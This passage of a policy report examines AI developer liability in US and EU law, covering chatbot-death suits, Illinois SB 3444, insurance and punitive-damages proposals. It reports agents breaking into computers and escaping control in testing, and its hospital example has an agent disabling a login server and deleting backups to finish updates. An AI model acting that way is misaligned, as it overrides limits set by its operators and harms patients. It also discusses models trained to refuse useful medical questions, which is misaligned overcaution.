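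In most of the suits over users' deaths, judges are still deciding whether and where the cases can proceed. In February 2026 a California judge combined a group of cases, including the Raines', into one proceeding, with 12 cases by the National Law Review's count. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The dispute was over whether a related case in state court should take priority, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg did not decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech.

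State governments can avoid some of these problems because they need not prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed suits that mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (compared in Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). To show deception, a state can compare a company's advertising with the company's test results. Florida took on a harder task in June by suing for negligence and strict liability as well as deceptive practices (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

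### What users and business customers sign

Developers can get some legal protection by contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers sent most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, unless the user opted out within 30 days. They also barred class actions and capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid over the past year. Many other online companies use similar clauses.

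Arbitration clauses can keep a case out of public view. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at age 15. She also said the company had claimed that the terms capped its liability at $100, which the company denied. Courts often let minors cancel contracts, but a family may spend months arguing about that before anyone considers its claims about the chatbot.

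OpenAI's business terms require customers to cover its costs if somebody sues over an application they built with its model. This clause moves costs between companies without reducing what a victim can claim. If a tutoring company's app built on the model harmed a child, the parents could still sue OpenAI, which could then ask the tutoring company to pay. If the tutoring company went bankrupt, OpenAI would bear the loss.

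Contracts protect developers least against the worst harms, because the victims usually never agreed to a contract. A hospital that loses its records to an AI agent hasn't accepted the developer's terms, and a state suing on behalf of the public isn't bound by the terms individual users accepted.

### The military-contractor defence

A developer that sells to the armed forces may have a defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. His father sued the manufacturer under state law.

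The Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. Without this rule, a state jury could penalise a company for building what the military had decided to buy.

The government contractor defence covers contractors generally, but it would probably give little protection to a developer that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else, because the government did not choose the design. A developer would have a better claim if it built a targeting model to detailed military specifications. But a language model's behaviour comes from training, so even a long specification may not cover a flaw that kills somebody. The duty to warn would also matter a lot, because developers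 know much more than the Pentagon about how their models fail.

### Federal preemption

Most injury suits rest on state law, so Congress can remove the right to bring them by overriding that law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, and Congress dropped it in July after the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by order.

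The effect of a preemption law on lawsuits would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, families could probably still sue for negligence, because negligence law covers other products too. If it overrode any state requirement concerning a model's design, companies would argue that a jury verdict also imposes such a requirement. Courts have accepted that argument for some federally approved products.

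### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois legislators considered a much more direct shield in 2026. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February by Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

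To earn this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a summary of its test results. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer would keep its immunity if it failed to notice a danger that a careful company would have found.

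The bill set no minimum standard of safety. A protocol had to summarize the developer's tests and safeguards, but nobody had to judge whether they were good enough. It also had to state whether the developer would use outside testers, so a developer could comply by writing that it would not. A developer could skip the protocol and the report if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

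The threshold would have produced strange results. Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon. If the weapon killed 60 people and seriously injured nobody else, the victims' families could sue for negligence, but if it killed 100, the developer would be immune. Companies usually have the most reason to be careful when a mistake could hurt the most people, and the bill would have weakened that reason in those cases.

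OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The bill also contained an idea that OpenAI had promoted in California the year before. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to accept federal and international safety frameworks as compliance with its own rules. SB 3444 would have done this for a developer that had a similar safety protocol and either agreed to follow the EU's code or let a federal agency evaluate its models. Unlike the California proposal, the Illinois bill would also have made compliance a basis for immunity from lawsuits.

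Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to widen developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, told *Fortune* that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. OpenAI later disavowed the bill. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

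SB 3444 has not made it out of committee. The Illinois senate extended the committee's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The bill could technically return before the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, notes that the law has no private right of action, so only the state can sue a company for breaking it. People injured by a model can still sue under ordinary law, so this is not a liability shield.

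### The November 2026 suits

Two large suits filed within four days in November could test several of these defences. Both are in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither is mainly about compensating victims. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. The state says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

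Most of the defences in the chatbot cases apply poorly to this suit. Section 230 protects a service from responsibility for other people's information, but here OpenAI's agents broke into computers themselves. The state doesn't need to prove that a model is a product, and it hasn't accepted OpenAI's terms of service. Causation is easier to prove than in a suicide case, because no user's decision came between the agents' actions and the damage. OpenAI could claim free-speech protection for its public statements about safety, though the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims.

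OpenAI will probably have to argue about fault and the limits of nuisance law. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Public nuisance traditionally covered problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and courts disagree about what else it covers. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021. If OpenAI wins on the nuisance question, it will be relying on a limit that also helps drug makers and paint companies.

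Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). Their complaint relies heavily on executives' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly" (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

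The nonprofits face more obstacles than the state does. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property to the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court made this easier for advocacy groups in 2023, when it held that money and staff time diverted to fighting a practice can count as a loss. The companies can also argue that the legislature already addressed frontier models in SB 53, because a 1999 ruling bars plaintiffs from using the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another law clearly permits. But SB 53 sets disclosure rules for developers and doesn't clearly permit them to build superintelligence.

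This suit will also test the free-speech defence more severely than California's, because companies facing a ban on new models could cite Castro's comparison of releasing a model to publishing. Even a judge who rejected that comparison might hesitate to decide national AI policy in a case between private parties.

AI developers mostly lack special legal protection today. Their contracts and their arguments about speech, causation and fault make it harder for plaintiffs to win, but other industries use them too. Supporters of the proposal have most reason to fear a future law like SB 3444, or a broad preemption clause in a federal AI bill. A rule against special shields would therefore mainly keep such provisions out of new laws, and would not help the families in the chatbot cases prove what caused a death.

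## What full liability would do

Without special shields, AI developers would face ordinary law, which has more than one rule for deciding who pays. The choice of rule has become more urgent because the Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits for much of AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) were less confident. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be, or whether the developer or the business using its model pays when an agent does damage.

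### One accident under three rules

Suppose a group of six hospitals hires a small software firm to look after its computers, and the firm uses an AI agent built on a frontier developer's model. One night the firm tells the agent to finish a backlog of security updates by morning. A login server keeps blocking the updates, so the agent disables it and then deletes the backup because it blocks them too. Staff lose access to patient records for two days. A woman having a stroke reaches a working scanner 90 minutes late and dies. The hospitals lose $45 million, and her family's claim against the developer is worth $5 million.

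**Negligence.** The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her death. The second is the hardest to show, because courts usually look for a particular careless act. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but not whether anyone should be selling agents that behave unpredictably. A developer that did what its rivals do would have a good chance of winning.

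The family would also need evidence from inside the company. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish liability easily. The hospitals could also lose because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes keeping negligence as the main rule but making it easier to use. Developers would have a duty to prevent financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. If a model did something that would be a crime if a person did it, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This rule would probably cover a model that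 deleted a hospital's backups.

Under **product liability**, the family must show that the model was a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the death. In many states, proving a design defect requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The family could propose an agent that asks a person before it deletes a backup. The developer might answer that an agent that keeps asking for permission is useless. In practice, this is close to a negligence argument, since both depend on what the developer should have done differently.

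Courts usually judge a product as it was when it left the seller. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that an AI system can change after that, so a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later.

Under **strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities**, a demolition company pays if its flying rubble hits a passer-by, however careful it was. If this rule applied to AI developers, the family would only have to show that the model caused the death, and that the death resulted from the kind of danger that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. But Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The company that made the dynamite usually isn't strictly liable, and the developer would argue that it is in the same position.

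| Rule | What the family must prove | The developer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused the death | It ran the tests that careful developers run |
| Product liability | The model is a product, and a defect in it caused the death | The model is a service, or no practical design would have been safer |
| Strict liability | The model caused the death through the danger that makes the activity abnormal | The software firm ran the agent, not the developer |

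The family must prove causation under all three. If prompt treatment would have given the patient only a 40% chance of survival, the delay probably didn't kill her, and the claim could fail. Some states let families recover for a lost chance of survival, mostly in suits against doctors.

### The Future of Life Institute's two bills

In July 2026 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would define a frontier model as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and its developer as the manufacturer. The family would still have to prove a defect, but the institute lists factors a court should consider, including whether people could control the model and how well the developer guarded against misuse and tested the model before release.

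The court would ask whether the testing was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". Testers should have had enough time and access to find foreseeable failures, and should have repeated the tests after any major improvement. The developer would have to keep its results for at least six years, along with records of any decision to release the model despite known risks. If it couldn't produce a relevant record, the court could assume that the record would have hurt the developer's case. This would help the hospital patient's family, because the developer would have more to lose by hiding a bad test result than by showing it. The bill would also give developers a reason to test well even with no regulator approving the tests, although a jury would judge the testing only after somebody had been hurt.

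The bill covers more companies than the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) suggests. The summary describes the covered models as trained with 10^26 operations. But the bill counts a company as a developer if it has done a training run of that size or if it controls a frontier model, which the bill defines by what the model could do. A start-up with a much smaller general-purpose model could be covered if the model might kill one person when nobody was controlling it.

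According to its summary, the bill would also protect small businesses from contracts that make them pay for a developer's mistakes. It would void such contracts, but it would also make the developer and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full judgment from any one of them, who would then have to recover the others' shares. If the hospitals' software firm had helped cause the harm through its own conduct, it could therefore have to pay the full judgment first and then seek the developer's share.

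Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) goes further. It declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which would settle the argument about dynamite makers. Developers would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, defined as:

- at least 100 deaths,
- substantial injury or illness of at least 500 people,
- more than $1 billion in property damage, or
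- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Only frontier developers could be liable under this bill, so the software firm would be exempt. The hospital accident would qualify only if a court decided that a two-day outage at six hospitals was a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims should not have to prove fault because they "can't prove what they can't see." That reasoning applies equally to the stroke patient's family, whether or not the outage meets the threshold.

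The thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion closely match those in SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported. That bill would have given developers immunity at roughly the point where the institute's bill would make them strictly liable. The institute's version fits the purpose of liability better. It counts deaths from one developer's models within 12 months, even in separate incidents, so it could cover suicides that California's SB 53 leaves out. But the first families to sue might not know which liability rule applied to them until the death count reached 100.

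### Bills in Congress and European law

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The stroke patient is a third party because she never chose to use the agent. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

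The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act has a similar aim. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Nobody intended the agent to delete the backups, so the clause seems to cover the accident. It would be harder to apply if a criminal deliberately used a model to attack the hospitals, because the model would have done what its user wanted.

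Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill about hacking. It would create civil and criminal liability for developers and operators of AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent did something a person could be prosecuted for. However, the bill might not help the stroke patient's family, because the agent had permission to use the hospitals' computers.

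The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in 2025 by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, covers almost any software that makes predictions or decisions, with no size threshold. A victim could win by proving a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. To prove that a design was defective, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. But a court could infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents usually result from defects, which is close to what Ramakrishnan wants. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it passed if the victim sued afterwards.

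The hospitals might not be able to recover their $45 million under the AI LEAD Act. The bill counts financial loss as harm, but its list of who may sue includes attorneys general and individuals and doesn't mention companies. The sponsors may have intended to include companies, since the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but the hospitals would have to argue that in court.

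The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce after sale.

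Only people can claim under the directive, so a European hospital seeking to recover lost income would have to rely on its contract or on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims suing for negligence. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

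| Law or proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | What the victim must prove besides causation | The hospital accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's product liability bill | Model text for states | A defect | Covers the family's claim |
| Institute's catastrophe bill | Model text for states | That the harm passed a threshold | Uncertain |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Apparently not carelessness | Probably covers the family's claim |
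| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | An unintended action against a third party | Probably covers the family's claim |
| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Covers the family's claim, but perhaps not the hospitals' |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December | A defect, which a court can sometimes presume | Would cover the family's claim in Europe |

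### Why liability should work, and when it can't

A company that doesn't pay for the harm it causes outsiders, which economists call an externality, will do too much of whatever causes it. LawAI, a legal research institute, applies this argument to frontier models. Making the company pay gives it a financial reason to prevent harm. Under negligence, a developer that has taken every customary precaution has no reason to worry about the remaining risk, but under strict liability it would still pay for any resulting harm, so it has to consider whether to release the model at all.

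Weil thinks liability suits AI because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he says liability's main advantage is that the government doesn't have to specify the right precautions. The companies have most of the expertise, and liability gives them a reason to use it. If a developer sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he wants it to consider waiting six months for better tools.

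The main limit on this argument is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a court could take at most $50 billion, so the developer's expected liability is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion. If a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk entirely, society would gain a net $8 billion, but the developer would be $1.5 billion worse off. It would therefore have no financial reason to take the precaution, even under strict liability with no cap.

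The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $200 billion. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, so the problem hardly affects it in this example. But market value can overstate what an AI company could pay victims, because much of that value reflects expected future profits, and investors would stop expecting those profits once the catastrophe happened.

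### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI shows how quickly that kind of value can disappear. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders and some of its staff, and much of it went to shareholders. Families were already starting to sue over harm to children.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It blamed high development costs. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that it wants to sell all or substantially all of its assets and that the court approved bidding rules on 4 November. In early December it announced a winning bid of just over $32 million, which still needs the court's approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces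 Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

Even if the whole sale price went to creditors, it would cover less than two-thirds of $50 million. A bankruptcy filing also pauses most lawsuits, and people with injury claims usually have to wait behind lenders who hold collateral. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take the assets free of old claims.

This doesn't show that lawsuits destroyed Character.AI, since the company gave a different reason and had settled the best-known case in January. But a family that won a $50 million verdict today would probably never collect most of it from the company. Megan Garcia's lawyers were wise to sue Google as well. The AI LEAD Act would help some victims by making a deployer liable in place of an insolvent developer, but it wouldn't have helped here because Character.AI ran its own app.

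### Insurance and shared funds

A car owner with few savings can still compensate a victim, because the law requires insurance. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to buy liability insurance before releasing a model. An insurer that inspected developers and charged careless ones more would also give developers a reason to take care before anything went wrong.

This would work well for companies like Character.AI. A policy covering a few hundred million dollars would have paid far more than the company's assets could. It would do much less about the $1 trillion risk, because existing policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, as Weil told AXRP. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $0.1 billion. Removing the risk would then save the $50 billion developer $0.6 billion instead of $0.5 billion, so the developer still wouldn't buy the $2 billion precaution.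 To make the precaution worth buying, the law would have to require about $150 billion of cover, more than any insurer sells.

Insurers would also struggle to set a fair premium, because they have no record of past AI catastrophes. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. The institute's catastrophe bill doesn't require insurance, although its supporters argue that no insurer could absorb the worst harms. The bill would therefore make the developer liable to the victims for a trillion dollars without providing a way to pay them.

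Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear site carries $500 million of private accident insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. The law limits nuclear power companies' liability to the combined total, roughly $16 billion.

If six AI developers each promised $20 billion to a similar fund, victims could receive up to $120 billion, more than twice what they could get from the $50 billion developer alone. But if the law also capped liability at the fund, as it does for nuclear power, the developer that caused the catastrophe would lose only $20 billion. Its expected liability would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion. The other five would have a combined expected liability of $1 billion and might press it to be careful, but even the $1.2 billion total is less than the precaution costs.

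Weil rejects the nuclear model for this reason. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's own solution is to make developers pay for catastrophes that almost happened. Courts can already award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Under his proposal, a jury that found a developer liable for a small accident would add an amount for the larger disaster the developer had risked. The stroke patient's family could argue that an agent that would delete a hospital's backups might also have deleted a power company's.

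This could solve the $50 billion developer's problem if small accidents are common enough. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as the $1 trillion catastrophe, which gives them a 10% chance. To make the developer bear the full $10 billion in expected harm, the jury would have to award $100 billion for a near miss. The developer can pay only $50 billion, so its expected cost would be about $5 billion, which is half the harm it risks but more than enough to make the $2 billion precaution worthwhile. If near misses were no more common than catastrophes, they would add only $0.5 billion to its expected cost, and the developer would not buy the precaution.

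In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil generalizes this calculation. If 1,000 warning shots occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If only ten occur, he doubts that punitive damages would be enough for the most extreme risks, and he would consider an FDA-style approval system as a backstop. A capable model that behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control might give no warning.

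American law would also have to change. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual damages would be constitutional. With $50 million in total losses, a jury in the hospital case could add about $450 million, not $100 billion. A 10% chance of that adds only $45 million to the developer's expected costs. Weil has some support from a 1993 case, in which the court upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

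Juries would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen, with experts on each side giving very different figures. Weil answers that individual juries can be wrong as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can tell whether juries would be biased. A jury that has just heard how a patient died may well overestimate the risk.

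Ramakrishnan raises the more worrying problem that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their models' dangers or disclosing what they find, because plaintiffs can use the evidence against them. Damages for near misses would make this worse, because a company that reported a small accident might have to pay damages on the scale of a large one. The institute's rule on missing records would reduce the temptation to destroy evidence, but it wouldn't make a company run an experiment whose result could be used against it.

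### Caution, open weights and slow courts

Critics of strict liability expect it to make developers too careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone misused the answer to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse, even though the answer helps most people who ask.

Weil replies that liability would slow AI only when the expected harm rivaled the benefits, which is when society should want caution. The disagreement is partly about who gets the benefits. In an invented example, a medical answer is worth $10 to the average user, earns the developer $1 and causes $2 of expected harm. Society gains $8 from each answer, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 on each and stop providing them. A careful developer could continue under a negligence rule. Weil has suggested subsidies for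 the kinds of AI that benefit outsiders, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could aim them precisely enough to change how a model answers a particular question.

The institute's catastrophe bill avoids much of this by leaving smaller harms to other laws, but it adds up deaths over a year. A chatbot with a billion users might contribute to 100 deaths through medical advice while preventing thousands, and the developer would be strictly liable for the 100 with no credit for the deaths it prevented.

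Full liability would be harder on open-weight developers, since they can't supervise downloaded copies and may earn nothing from them. The bill would make them strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by altered versions. Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability could discourage useful open releases, which let independent researchers study models and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. By contrast, a federal policy outline summarised in The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

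Removing all responsibility for misuse seems too generous to a developer that knew its safeguards could be removed for 20 cents. But strict liability might move open releases abroad rather than stop them. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers. That would let an American victim sue a Chinese developer, but not collect damages if the developer had no American assets.

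Courts are also slow. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the case lasted until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut the amount to about $500 million. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a dollar due in ten years as worth 39 cents today. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay would reduce the present value of the developer's expected liability from $0.5 billion to about $0.2 billion.

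A lawsuit can still change a company's behaviour before a verdict. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, two months before it settled with Garcia, though regulators and the press were also pushing it to act. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to rein in AI companies while Washington is deadlocked. His argument is most convincing for harms like those to Character.AI's users, which happen one at a time and leave someone able to sue. Even Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence against other liability rules, concludes that liability alone is not enough for frontier AI, and wants the government or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

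## Should approval protect a company from lawsuits?

A developer that has spent months convincing a regulator that its model is safe enough will object if a jury later disagrees. Someone harmed by the model will reply that the regulator may have missed something, and that they still have hospital bills to pay. Supporters of the proposal want AI companies treated like drug makers, but American law on medical products resolves this dispute in several ways.

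### Brand-name drugs

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan into her vein, but some of it reached an artery, where it causes gangrene. Doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. A jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, should have warned more strongly about this method of injection, and awarded her $7.4 million.

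The FDA had approved Phenergan's label, so Wyeth argued that federal law preempted Levine's claim. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A drug company normally needs the FDA's permission to change a label, but it may strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth could therefore have satisfied both the FDA and the Vermont jury. Levine's lawyers presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, which gave Wyeth reason to strengthen the warning.

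Wyeth also argued that a jury shouldn't second-guess the FDA's expert judgment. The majority answered that Congress had known about lawsuits over drugs for 70 years without barring them, although it had restricted suits over medical devices in 1976. The trial court had also found no sign that the FDA gave the injection method more than passing attention. Under the ruling, a drug company can still avoid liability if it has clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

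### Generic drugs and medical devices

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic versions of a stomach drug for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe disorder that causes involuntary movements. They too sued over weak warnings, but the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version, so the manufacturers could not legally have strengthened their warnings.

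The majority admitted that the difference from Levine's case "makes little sense" from the two women's point of view, because the women could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug. Generics made up 75% of American prescriptions by 2009. In 2013 the Supreme Court also barred claims that a generic drug's design is defective when those claims depend on the drug's warnings.

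Medical device makers have stronger protection because Congress wrote it into the 1976 law. States may not impose safety requirements on a device that differ from the FDA's or add to them. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after one of its balloon catheters burst in his artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic, reasoning that a jury verdict against an approved design would amount to a state requirement. The majority added that the FDA weighs a device's harms against its benefits to other patients, while a jury sees only the patient it injured.

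This protection depends on a thorough review. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full device approval, according to a Department of Justice brief. In 1996 the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that reached the market through a shorter review, which took the agency about 20 hours. Even after a full review, a patient can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's requirements.

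Whether federal approval protects a company from lawsuits depends on what Congress wrote in the relevant law. John Durnell won $1.25 million from Monsanto after a jury agreed that its weedkiller Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one, and federal law bars states from requiring pesticide labels to say anything different. In June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict by seven votes to two. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to help companies in other industries with similar clauses in their federal laws, such as cosmetics. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) warns against reading the decision as a general rule that federal approval bars lawsuits.

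### Vaccines and small aircraft

Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough drove two of its three American manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress feared shortages, and in 1986 it created a compensation scheme for people injured by childhood vaccines.

A family seeking compensation for a vaccine injury applies to a special federal court and doesn't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If the injury appears on an official list and began soon enough after the vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The award for a death is $250,000. A tax on vaccines funds the awards, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. Families can reject an award and sue, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they can't claim the vaccine's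 design was defective.

The vaccine scheme protects manufacturers and still compensates victims. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that victims receive about 85% of the money under the scheme but only about half in ordinary injury litigation, where the rest goes to lawyers and administration. But writing the scheme's list of covered injuries requires decades of medical records, and nobody could write such a list for a frontier model. The case for protecting AI developers is also weaker than it was for vaccine makers, since no frontier developer has stopped selling models because of lawsuits.

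Congress gave makers of small aircraft a different kind of protection. In 1994 it barred most lawsuits over small aircraft and their parts once they are more than 18 years old, because any design flaws would probably have appeared by then. An aircraft can fly for 40 years, so manufacturers could previously be sued over designs finished decades earlier. American production of small planes had fallen from nearly 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1993, and manufacturers blamed the cost of liability. After the law passed, Cessna resumed making piston-engined planes, which it had stopped doing in 1986.

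The limit doesn't protect a manufacturer that hid a relevant danger from the FAA, and people on the ground can still sue if an old plane crashes and injures them. The defence depends only on the plane's age, not on federal approval of its design. Copying the 18-year limit for AI would achieve almost nothing, because few models stay in use for even two years.

| Product | Does approval stop an injured person from suing? | Main reason |
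|---|---|---|
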